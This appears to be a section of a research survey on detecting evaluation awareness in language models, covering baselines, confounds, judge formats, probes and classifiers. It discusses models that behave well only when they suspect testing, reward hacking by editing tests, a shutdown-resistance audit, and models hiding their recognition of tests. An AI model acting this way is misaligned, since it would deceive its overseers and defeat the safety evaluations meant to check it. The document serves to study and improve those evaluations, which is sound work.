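Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness does not necessarily spoil a test. Suppose a request to make a model care less about its own survival leads the target to suspect an evaluation. The target will probably also suspect one when real researchers make the same request, so the test would still show how it behaves in deployment. A test that removed the suspicion would be less accurate.

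There is some evidence that real tasks arouse suspicion in models. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to compare real transcripts, it consistently rated harmful WildChat conversations as the least realistic. AISI's researchers also saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse two of their own requests during ordinary work, including one to format the text of the sabotage scenarios. Refusing is different from suspecting a test, but the models also often refused in those scenarios, so at least one reaction to this kind of task also occurs in real use.

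However, the suspicion may be much weaker in deployment. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations, and the models mentioned a test in only about 1% of their responses, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5 in the AISI scenarios. The requests were very different, so the gap doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that evaluators have to measure suspicion in deployment rather than assume it matches the level in tests.

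Models do not yet perform some high-stakes tasks in deployment, so there are no deployment samples of those tasks to compare with evaluations. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they test for arise only in such tasks. Their argument requires the same mix of tasks in evaluation and deployment, and an evaluation that includes these tasks cannot meet that requirement.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also fade once it is given real work. Suppose 99 out of 100 requests to retrain an AI company's next model are tests. A model that receives one has good reason to be 99% sure it is a test. If the company later hands this work over to the model, the proportions might reverse, and the same request would justify only 1% suspicion. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass every evaluation before the handover and misbehave afterward.

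If a model suspects a test as often in deployment as in evaluation, the evaluation can still be accurate, but the model isn't necessarily safe. A model that mistakes real work for a test can do real damage, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026. An evaluation in which the model also believed it was being tested would have correctly predicted this behavior.

Developers can find real counterparts for high-stakes tasks more easily than outsiders can, because their internal traffic may already include some. If a high-stakes task has no real counterpart, re-creating ordinary tasks can show that the simulator is convincing, but not how the model would treat the dangerous task if it were real.

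### Clues that have nothing to do with testing

A judge can score well by using differences that come from how the researchers collected the transcripts. These differences would not help a model recognise a test while working on it, so they make the evaluations look easier to detect than they are. Some other differences hide a judge's ability and make the evaluations look harder to detect than they are.

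Differences in severity between the samples are a common problem. If all the deployment transcripts show harmless coding, a judge can identify the test by picking the more dangerous situation. Kissane and colleagues addressed this with a second deployment sample of 30 transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations involving misuse, and ten with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Lim and Neo included ten sessions with misbehaving agents among their 30 real ones, so that misbehaviour alone would not identify an audit.

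When researchers can't control for topic by pairing transcripts of the same task, they can at least keep one project from dominating the sample. Lim and Neo chose 100 SWE-chat sessions for their audits by taking them from each project in turn, because a purely random draw would have taken about 30 from one project.

Length can also give a transcript away. When Kissane and colleagues hid an audit among several WildChat conversations, the judge noted that the audit was much longer than the rest, though they doubted that the judge treated length as a sign of testing. The remedy is to match the length distributions of the two samples. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, started with test questions that had a median of 248 characters and user messages with a median of 113. Devbunova sorted the test questions into 30 bands by length, then drew as many user messages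 from each band as it had test questions.

The same experiments show how misleading format can be. Devbunova trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate benchmark questions from casual user messages. When a language model rewrote real users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations, because it had learned to recognise the format of benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the same concern about evidence for evaluation awareness in general.

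The remedy is to include both formats in both samples. After Devbunova retrained the probe this way, it mislabelled 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly labelled all the conversational test prompts, all of which it had previously missed. But those prompts came from one collection of dialogues, so the retrained probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

Formatting can affect the results even when the words are identical. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that moving the system prompt and tool descriptions from the end of each file to the beginning changed the win rates, especially for Claude Opus 4.7. Both samples should therefore go through the same conversion before a judge sees them.

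A judge may be able to tell an old collection from a newer one by the dates and events in it. A WildChat conversation can't contain references to anything that happened after April 2024, whereas an audit from 2026 can. The best solution is to draw both samples from the same months. If that isn't possible, researchers can replace dates and version numbers in both samples by the same procedure, since editing only one might leave inconsistencies that a judge could notice.

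Truncation can also reveal which sample a transcript came from. Researchers often shorten real transcripts to fit a judge's memory or to isolate an incident. Li and colleagues cut 13 real examples of misbehaviour to a fixed-width window, and a judge could learn to associate the abrupt edges with deployment. Cutting both samples by the same rule avoids this. Ahlqvist and colleagues did so in their same-task comparison by ending every transcript before the user's second message.

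The hardest difference to remove may be which model wrote the responses. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding transcripts from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like deployment, and which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. When the researchers replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation with the judge's own, the original model's identity still explained between 8% and 11%.

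To test whether users' requests explained the ranking, Li and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation and had the judges write new responses. The ranking reversed, and requests sent to Opus 4.5 looked the most test-like. Opus 4.5's style had made the original conversations look less test-like, enough to outweigh the effect of the requests.

Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family. An unreleased model has no deployment transcripts, so they have to come from its predecessors. If there are too few, a statistical correction can partly adjust the scores of each family's transcripts towards those of the judge's family. This correction raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07, which suggests that mixing transcripts from different families had hidden some of the judges' ability. However, Li and colleagues could check the correction on only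 six models, and they don't present it as an estimate with known error.

### Comparing real transcripts with each other

Since matching can't remove every difference, researchers also need to know what score real transcripts would get. Lim and Neo took ten real coding sessions and had an auditor continue them, which produced 90 audits. A judge compared both the audits and the original sessions with 30 other real sessions. The audits won 42% of the time, which is below the 50% target but close to the original sessions' 43%. Audits that the auditor built from scratch won 29%.

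The baseline therefore greatly affects the verdict. But it is based on only ten sessions, and each continuation begins with part of a real session, so the judge was partly reading real text.

Kissane and colleagues instead drew both sides of each pair from the same mixed sample of 30. The average win rate has to be about 50%, because every win for one real transcript is a loss for another, so the useful information is in the differences between groups. Coding sessions won most often, followed by conversations with vulnerable users and then harmful WildChat conversations.

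An audit about a harmful request should therefore aim to match the win rate of real harmful requests, which may be well below 50%. The baseline must also come from the same judge as the main result, since Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias against harmful conversations than Sonnet 4.5.

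## Asking a language model to tell them apart

Researchers usually have a language model judge the two samples, often the target itself. They can look for suspicion that the model voices without being asked, ask it afterwards whether a transcript was a test, have it rate the transcript's realism, or have it choose between two transcripts.

The choice of method can reverse the answer, as AISI's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 already suggested. The system card for that model (the report that accompanies a new release), from Anthropic, gives AISI's results for three models on three measures:

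| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unasked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the evaluation out of a pair | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 looks like the least aware model in the top row and the most aware in the other two. Opus 4.5 picked the evaluation out of a pair 72% of the time but recognised only 12.5% of evaluations shown one at a time, perhaps because it was reluctant to answer "evaluation". Guessing gives 50% on pairs, but a single question has no fixed chance level, so the 45.5% and the 80% can't be compared directly.

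### Scanning for unprompted suspicion

Researchers measure verbalised awareness by having a second model, the scanner, read the target's reasoning and answers and flag any statement that the situation looks like a test. Kissane and colleagues tell the scanner not to flag a target merely for responding to facts in the scenario. For example, if the developer in the scenario won't release any model that scores above 50%, the scanner should ignore a target that considers scoring lower but flag one that remarks that the whole setup seems designed to check its honesty. The scanner must also quote the words it relied on so that a person can find them in the transcript.

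The result depends heavily on what counts as suspicion. Souly and colleagues count any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one. They note that models often do the task anyway and later reason confidently as if the scenario were real, so their figures don't measure how often a model believed it was in a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) separates remarks that somebody is evaluating the model from remarks that a prompt looks like a test question. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B produced test-question remarks in 44.5% of cases and evaluator remarks in 1.5%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%. Which benchmark looks more recognisable as a test therefore depends on which remarks the scanner counts.

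The same model also mentioned an evaluator in 9.5% of real WildChat conversations, not far below its rate of 14.0% on HarmBench. Some WildChat users were probably testing the chatbot. Still, anyone who scanned only the evaluation transcripts would have attributed the whole 14.0% to the benchmark.

A scan misses any suspicion that the target model doesn't write down or that the researchers can't read. Souly and colleagues recorded no suspicion from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

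The rate also depends on the scenarios. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw so much stated awareness in an early version of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. AISI measured a rate of 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

The low sensitivity is clear in a comparison of black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to the openings of 976 conversations, half from benchmarks and half from real use. A scan of the models' reasoning classified almost all the conversations from both sources as real use.

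Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different message, and it often does so after the target has voiced suspicion. One audit can therefore contain several branches, which makes it harder to count how often targets voice suspicion. Souly and colleagues report the rate in the last branch, in any branch and on average across branches. The last branch tends to show the least suspicion, because the auditor has already abandoned some of the branches where the target voiced it.

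Kissane and colleagues tried using this deliberately. They told the auditor to go back and rewrite its message whenever the target voiced suspicion, and ran it on about 111 scenarios. Stated awareness fell in the final branches, but they abandoned the approach. An auditor that retries until the target stops mentioning tests may have made the scenario more convincing, or it may only have found a branch in which the target didn't voice its suspicion. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity when it revised Petri's scenarios by hand to reduce stated awareness. It expects unstated awareness to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much.

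### Asking afterwards whether it was a test

The current form of the after-the-fact question comes from a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues. Souly and colleagues reused the wording in the AISI case study. They presented each finished transcript to the model as its own earlier conversation and added the question as another user message.

A question that mentions evaluations may prime the judge to suspect one. When asked directly about the same 976 conversations, every model except GPT-5 Mini identified most of the benchmark prompts but also called most of the real prompts evaluations. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no produced the same over-suspicion.

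A less leading approach is to ask what the user really wanted and have a second model check whether the answer mentions testing. This produced fewer false alarms but missed more evaluations, so overall accuracy was about the same. The question could still prime the models. In early trials, they treated about a quarter of the conversations as evaluations only because being asked to guess the user's motives sounded like something a tester would ask. Telling the second model to disregard that reason reduced this to about 5% of conversations.

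Li and colleagues rely on the AUC as a partial defence against this priming. If the question makes a judge equally more suspicious of every transcript, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though the false-alarm rate rises. The defence fails if the question raises suspicion unevenly, as it might if a judge became much more suspicious of an odd but genuine conversation while barely changing its view of an obvious test. Measuring this uneven effect would require a question that doesn't prime the judge, but any direct question about evaluations does.

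Recent judges score well above chance by this measure. Li and colleagues tested twelve, and the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the wording changes the result

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, compared 162 ways of asking. A judge's probabilities on individual questions were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it was right, but the average over many questions was better calibrated. A question that worked well for one model and dataset often did worse on another. An answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' own labels, and the researchers often disagreed with one another about how real a scenario looked.

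A reader of that report tried two of its questions on 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic. The plainer one asked whether an interaction was meant to help a real user or to test the AI. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it was real on all three attempts for 94 of the prompts, and the other six looked like they might be internal tests. The second question was framed as a request from an auditor who had found synthetic evaluations mixed in with user data. It led Sonnet 4 to flag far more prompts, including some that were clearly ordinary work.

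Li and colleagues built a set of 20 questions and found that two reasonable wordings can measure different things. They had GPT-5.4 judge transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, one of software repairs and one of professional tasks. It called 0–5% of the transcripts evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of them when asked where the interaction came from. Both answers are defensible, since fixing a bug is a practical task even when the bug comes from a benchmark. The question about origin seems more relevant to evaluation awareness, because a model that knows its task comes from a benchmark knows that it is being tested.

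No single question was among the best for every judge. One that Li and colleagues selected for five of six models was no better than chance for GPT-5.4. So they chose up to five questions for each judge, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the combination that best separated the two samples. They then tested it on held-out transcripts, because a combination can look good by luck on the transcripts used to choose it. Using one fixed set for all judges lowered the AUC by as much as 0.08, which is more than half the gap between their best and worst judges.

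Some questions also contain a mistaken assumption. Li and colleagues dropped one of the 2025 benchmark's five questions because it implied that all real use comes from people. A judge that relied on it would misclassify real automated traffic, such as a company's system for sorting email.

### What an answer afterwards can't show

Donnelly and colleagues note that asking in a separate interaction does not reveal whether the model recognised the test in the original one.

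A model may also recognise *prefill*, which is text that somebody else has inserted into its side of the conversation. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish altered from unaltered versions of its past output with 55–68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A model might therefore suspect a test if researchers load another model's conversation into its context, because the replies don't sound like its own.

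The reader who tested the Claude Code traffic raised a related concern. If the loaded conversation shows the model behaving badly, the model may call the situation fake to excuse that behavior, even if it would have thought the situation was real at the time. To avoid this, the reader put the whole conversation into a single message as a document to classify.

Finally, a model could lie, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer these questions honestly. A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

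### Rating realism from 0 to 10

Kissane and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a full transcript and ask whether the transcript's main purpose is to help a real user or to test the AI. Sonnet 4.5 answers with a number from 0 (certainly an evaluation) to 10 (certainly real).

Sonnet 4.5's ratings clustered around a few values on the scale. Its ratings of real transcripts fell into two groups, and it confidently rated some real Claude Code sessions as evaluations. A judge that answers only 1 or 9 is in effect answering yes or no, which leaves few thresholds for the ROC curve.

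Because of these false alarms, an audit's score of 3 is hard to interpret until the same judge has rated some real transcripts. The interpretation also depends on the question's wording, which is about purpose rather than origin.

Li and colleagues get a finer scale by asking several yes-or-no questions and using the share of "evaluation" answers as the score. Five questions allow only six possible scores, but those scores don't depend on the judge's sense of what a rating of 7 means.

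A model's probability ratings and yes-or-no answers do not always agree. On the 976 conversations, Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers tried repeating the questions on one model, GPT-5 Mini, and agreement did not noticeably improve, so random variation in the answers is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

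### Comparing pairs and the realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, wanted a measure that did not depend on the judge's calibration. They paired an audit transcript with each of a set of real transcripts, told the judge that one of each pair was real and the other synthetic, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit transcript, and the target is 50%.

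Their main audits tested for reward hacking, which here means making a failing software test pass without properly fixing the code, for example by editing the test. In each of the five scenarios, the auditor gives the target a codebase with a real bug and a test with a requirement no fix can satisfy, and the user asks the target not to change the tests. An honest target has to report that the test is impossible to pass.

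Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target. Kissane and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, with up to 60 turns per audit, and kept only the final branch. Sonnet 4.5, this time with extended reasoning, then compared every audit with 25 real Claude Code transcripts. The 1,250 pairs for each version of the auditor come from only 50 audits and one person's coding sessions.

Audits with standard Petri won 4.6% of the time. Kissane and colleagues then gave the auditor a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and search tools, so it no longer had to invent everything. The win rate rose to 32.8%. Giving the auditor only the system prompts and tool definitions also raised it substantially. The folder included code that closely matched the scenarios, such as a real bug from the plotting library Matplotlib, but less relevant material worked only slightly worse.

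The judge's reasoning suggests why the folder helped. When Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified an audit, its reasoning described the transcript as "too clean" much less often if the auditor had used real material. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger codebase is harder for an auditor to keep track of.

Adding real material helped little in a more dramatic scenario, in which the target, Claude Sonnet 4, learns from a message that a newer model is about to replace it and has permission to edit the script that will shut it down. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with their mixed sample of coding sessions, harmful requests and vulnerable users. The win rate was close to 0% even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised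 it only to 19.3%. The material did consistently help on three routine coding tasks.

Sonnet 4.5 tends to suspect that harmful conversations are tests, even when they are real, which probably also lowers the win rate of a scenario like this. A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, separated that bias from actual flaws in an audit by comparing the reasons the judge gave when it was right with those it gave when it mistook a real conversation for the test. The judge cited harmful content in both cases. It rarely cited a suspiciously neat storyline or unrealistic user behaviour when it was wrong, so those two reasons are better clues to what an auditor needs to fix.

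The companion study also shows that the win rate depends heavily on how much text the judge sees. Giving the auditor a model that writes realistic user messages raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, almost to chance, when the judge saw only the opening message of each conversation. It didn't raise the win rate when the judge saw the full conversations.

### Did the more realistic audits change behaviour?

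Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked its tests when the audits became more realistic. The rate rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, but the error bars were wide.

Realism may still matter despite this result. At a win rate of 32.8%, the judge still identified the audit about two times in three, so the target may have had enough evidence of a test in either version. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident about its situation, in which case a moderate improvement in realism would have no effect. Sonnet 4.5 may also hack tests for reasons unrelated to whether anyone is watching, and a win rate isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

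### When the order decides the answer

Language models can favour a transcript because it comes first or second. A later check of the realism win rate used ten Petri audits and ten WildChat conversations about technical work. Half the audits were about resisting shutdown and half were about tampering with monitoring. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compared every audit with every conversation in both orders.

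Both judges picked an audit as more realistic more often when it came second. Its win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as a constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second. The bias also appeared in audits that used the real prompts and codebases from Kissane and colleagues.

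Showing each pair in both orders keeps the bias from favouring either sample, but it doesn't make the judge better. A judge that always picks the second transcript as the more realistic would pick the audit 0% of the time when it comes first and 100% of the time when it comes second. The average would be 50%, the same score a perfect simulation would get. Reports should therefore give the result for each order as well as the average.

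The judges' comparisons also disagreed with their own ratings. They rated each transcript alone three times, from 0 to 10, and every real conversation had a higher average rating than every audit. If the comparisons had matched these ratings, audits would never have won. Even with the order balanced, audits won 28–45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4–7% with Opus 4.5.

Position bias can explain only part of this gap for Sonnet 4.5. If it had decided 43% of pairs by position alone and judged the rest perfectly, audits would have won about 21% of the time. The rest suggests that seeing two transcripts together made Sonnet 4.5 less sure of differences it could detect in each one alone, even though a side-by-side comparison should be easier. However, the check covered only two judges from one company and twenty transcripts. It also compared simulated coding sessions with chat conversations,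 which a judge might tell apart by their form alone.

Ruck and colleagues list two other biases that affect paired comparisons in general, preferences for longer answers and for a model's own writing. They also note that comparing pairs can reveal subtle differences in quality that single scores miss, at least when nothing in the material is misleading. So there is a case for using both paired comparisons and single scores.

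### Which format is closest to the model's own situation?

Asking about a single transcript matches a model's situation during use more closely than asking about a pair. The model takes part in one conversation, with no real transcript to compare it with and no information that exactly one of two conversations is fake. It also has to act before the conversation ends, so the match is closer still if researchers cut the transcript just before the target's important decision.

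It is less clear whether the judge should read the transcript as its own conversation or as a document showing someone else's. The first seems more faithful to the target's position. But with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as judges, the two methods' results on the 976 conversations differed by about as much as two runs of the same method. This was a preliminary check on models that are now old. Loading the transcript as the target's own history seems reasonable if the target wrote it. If another model did, presenting it as a document avoids the problem of unfamiliar replies.

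The most useful format depends on what evaluators want to learn. To estimate how suspicious a model usually is, they should stay close to its real situation and avoid mentioning tests, which favours scanning and single transcripts. To find out whether a model *could* recognise the tests, they should use whichever format separates the samples best, because if any judge can tell them apart, the samples must contain clues. In the order check, an evaluator who saw only Sonnet 4.5's paired comparisons might have concluded that the audits were fairly convincing, but its single ratings separated the two samples perfectly.

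### A protocol for model judges

Evaluators should run both single ratings and paired comparisons on the same transcripts. With 30 audits and 30 real transcripts, rating each transcript on five questions takes only 300 judgements, while comparing every audit with every real transcript in both orders takes 1,800. Ahlqvist and colleagues used this full paired design to compare two kinds of audit directly, with 24 of each and up to 1,152 judgements for each target. If that takes too many judgements, comparing fewer pairs in both orders is better than comparing every pair in one order. Evaluators should report the win rate for each order and the share of pairs in which the judge changed its answer when the order changed.

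Evaluators should use several wordings of the question, including some about where the transcript came from and some that don't mention evaluation. One of Li and colleagues' indirect questions is whether anyone would suffer real consequences if the model's answer were subtly wrong. Evaluators should choose the best wordings for each judge using one part of the data and report results from the rest. They should also publish the result for each wording, because an average would have hidden GPT-5.4's opposite answers about motivation and origin.

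Several judges are necessary because their abilities differ widely. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 judge the same 20 audits, one model was far better than the other at detecting them. The judges should include the target model and at least one strong model from another company, which may not share the target's biases. The best judge's score should be reported separately, as with readers of medical images.

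Each format also needs its own deployment baseline. Researchers should run the same scanner on real transcripts, ask the judge the same questions about them, and include some pairs in which both transcripts are real.

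## Human judges and trained classifiers

Li and colleagues reason that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted, so asking a model directly gives a rough upper bound on its evaluation awareness. The bound fails if the model could do better than its answers suggest. The model may not try hard, because nothing depends on its answer. It may not know what is normal in a company's own traffic, because it has never seen labelled transcripts from it. It could also deliberately answer badly to hide its ability.

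Trained classifiers and human judges avoid some of these problems. A classifier learns from labelled transcripts, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model is willing to answer. Researchers can pay people to try hard, and have little reason to doubt what they report.

### Linear probes

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns that list into a single score. The usual way to build one is to run the model on some evaluation prompts and some deployment prompts, average the activations for each group at one layer, and subtract:

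v = (E − D) / ‖E − D‖

E is the average for the evaluation prompts, D is the average for the deployment prompts, and the division scales the result to length 1. The score for a new prompt with activations a is the dot product a · v, which is higher when the activations lie further in the "evaluation" direction. Ranking prompts by this score gives an ROC curve and an AUC without asking the model any questions.

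In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes for the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, one at each of its 80 layers for each of six training sets. For the simplest training set, they asked the model whether it was aware of being in an evaluation and contrasted its activations at the answer "yes" with those at "no". They tested the probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. The best probe from each training set had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83.

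The probe from the simplest set scored 0.82. A random direction scored 0.52, and ranking the prompts by length scored 0.58. A probe trained only on yes-or-no answers, with no mention of testing, scored 0.68, so a probe could gain more than half of the main probe's advantage over chance without learning anything about evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best layers using the same test prompts, which makes the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new data.

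They then ran the probe on four sets of deception tests. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as tests, 94% of those about sandbagging, 81% of those about role-playing and 37% of those in a set called AI Liar. Devbunova ran probes for a smaller Llama model on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Those probes classified none of the prompts as tests, even after the retraining that balanced the prompts' format, and Devbunova concludes that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors. The models and prompts differed between the two studies, but every prompt in both came from a test, so a probe's results on a benchmark can depend heavily on its training.

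### Do larger models have a stronger signal?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size following a power law, and suggested using the law to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

There were already reasons to doubt the trend. The study measured each probe by how far its AUC was from 0.5 in either direction and kept each model's best layer, so a model with more layers had more chances to get a high score by luck. Changing the template that formats a conversation substantially changed the result for GPT-OSS-20B. The study also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, citing reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

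In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen back to the models tested, using six sizes of Qwen, three of Gemma and two of Llama. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the same 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC, best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
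| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 50.8% |
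| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.69 | 51.5% |

Manek's results don't follow a power law. The signal peaks at 3 billion parameters in Qwen and gets weaker with size in Gemma 2. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. These results make the forecast hard to rely on, but they don't directly contradict the earlier measurements, because the two studies used different versions of Gemma and Llama.

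The last two columns are more useful for choosing a judge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than chance when asked, yet its activations separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well, so asking alone would have suggested that it couldn't tell them apart. Part of this gap is an artefact. A model that nearly always gives the same answer scores about 50% however good its ranking is, and Manek, too, reports the best layer. The smallest Llama model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. But for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, asking worked about as well as probing.

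### What a probe detects

A probe can separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts even if the model never uses the difference. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every probe separated WildChat conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, MASK, with an AUC above 0.7. But the probe's score for a prompt barely correlated with whether the model then said it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models the strongest correlation was weaker than the one a random direction produced.

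This could mean that the models recognised tests without saying so, or that the probes detected the style of benchmark questions, as Devbunova's did. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know which individual prompts the models recognised as tests, and they can't learn that from ordinary data.

Donnelly and colleagues got around this by training a model to reveal when it believes it is being evaluated. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe this. Further training taught the model to use the sign without discussing the sign or the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset they tested with a system prompt stating that the conversation was not an evaluation. Stating that it was an evaluation raised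 the rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten probes, all built on the original model, could predict which prompts would produce the sign. The best had a median AUC of 0.66 across four datasets. A probe based on the same earlier work as Heidari and colleagues' had a median of 0.49, no better than guessing. A newer tool that translates activations into likely words did slightly better than the best probe, at 0.72, and a model trained to answer questions about activations did slightly worse, at 0.63.

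So a kind of probe that can tell a benchmark from a chat log may be useless for telling whether the model noticed it was being tested. This result comes from a single model, though, and without a hint in the system prompt that model mostly reacted to exam-style questions and seldom to harmful requests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams report more encouraging results in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used models trained to write Python code differently in evaluations, and resampled the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. Probes trained only on non-coding prompts still told evaluation from deployment in the responses, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

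Whether the model noticed the difference matters less when the goal is to measure how distinguishable two sets of transcripts are. A high AUC from a probe on new data shows that the transcripts contain clues that separate the two sets, but a low AUC is only weak evidence that they don't, because the clues might not lie along a single direction in the activations or might be clearest at another layer. Outside researchers can't read a closed model's activations, but they can run its transcripts through an open-weight model and probe that model instead. The result then describes the transcripts, not the closed model.

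### Fine-tuned classifiers and what to hold out

To build a fine-tuned classifier, researchers take a language model, add an output that gives a single score, and adjust the model's weights until the score separates labelled evaluation transcripts from labelled deployment transcripts. Fine-tuning can teach the model to look for new clues, whereas a probe can use only what the model already represents. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a model to hide its ability, because training rewards correct answers directly. There is little published evidence on how well these classifiers separate evaluation from deployment, so the case for them rests mostly on this reasoning.

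A more powerful classifier is also better at finding shortcuts. Suppose researchers run a shutdown scenario 50 times and put 40 of the transcripts in the training set and 10 in the test set. The classifier can label all 10 correctly by memorising the name of the fictional company. It has learned to recognise that scenario, which a target that had never seen it couldn't do.

Donnelly and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in BBH, the set of reasoning puzzles. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.97. One of their probes would have looked excellent if tested only on BBH, where it scored 0.93, but it scored close to 0.5 on the other three datasets.

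The remedy is to hold out whole kinds of evaluation from training. If the training set contains tests of shutdown resistance and data theft, the test set should contain something else, such as sabotage of a monitoring system. For deployment, all the data from some users or projects should be kept out of training. Heidari and colleagues partly did this. They used mathematics and truthfulness benchmarks for calibration and MASK for the test, but took the deployment prompts from WildChat both times.

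Another reason to hold out whole kinds of scenarios is that evaluators build tests for only some of the ways a model could misbehave. If they have written many scenarios about stealing data and none about sabotaging a monitor, a classifier will learn to treat an opportunity to steal data as a sign of a test. The target model has no information about which scenarios the evaluators chose to write, so it can't use that clue.

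An ordinary random split is still useful because once an evaluation has been public for a while, later models may have trained on descriptions or transcripts of it and could then recognise it much as the classifier does. It makes sense to report both numbers, along with the result for each held-out kind, because a good average can hide a scenario that the classifier spots every time.

Even a well-tested classifier can rely on accidental differences in how researchers collected the transcripts. For example, every deployment transcript might show a newer version of some software package. The target might detect the version number, but nobody has told it which version indicates a test.

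### A trusted human team

All these classifiers judge existing transcripts. A model being evaluated can also investigate its environment, and the most direct way to measure that ability would be to put the model in both a test and a real deployment and have it look for differences. But an untrusted model could do damage in a real deployment, and it could also pretend to find nothing.

A UK proposal from 2026 would have people, instead of the model, try to tell tests from real use. A trusted team, aided by language models, would work in proxy evaluations and proxy deployments without being told which is which. A proxy evaluation closely follows the real one but is adapted for people to use. A proxy deployment gives the team real power, including coding tools, internet access and the ability to run jobs on a computing cluster. The team would explore each environment, for example by checking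 whether commands return believable results, and then decide which kind it is. The researchers would then fine-tune a classifier on the labelled records of these sessions, in case it can find clues the team missed.

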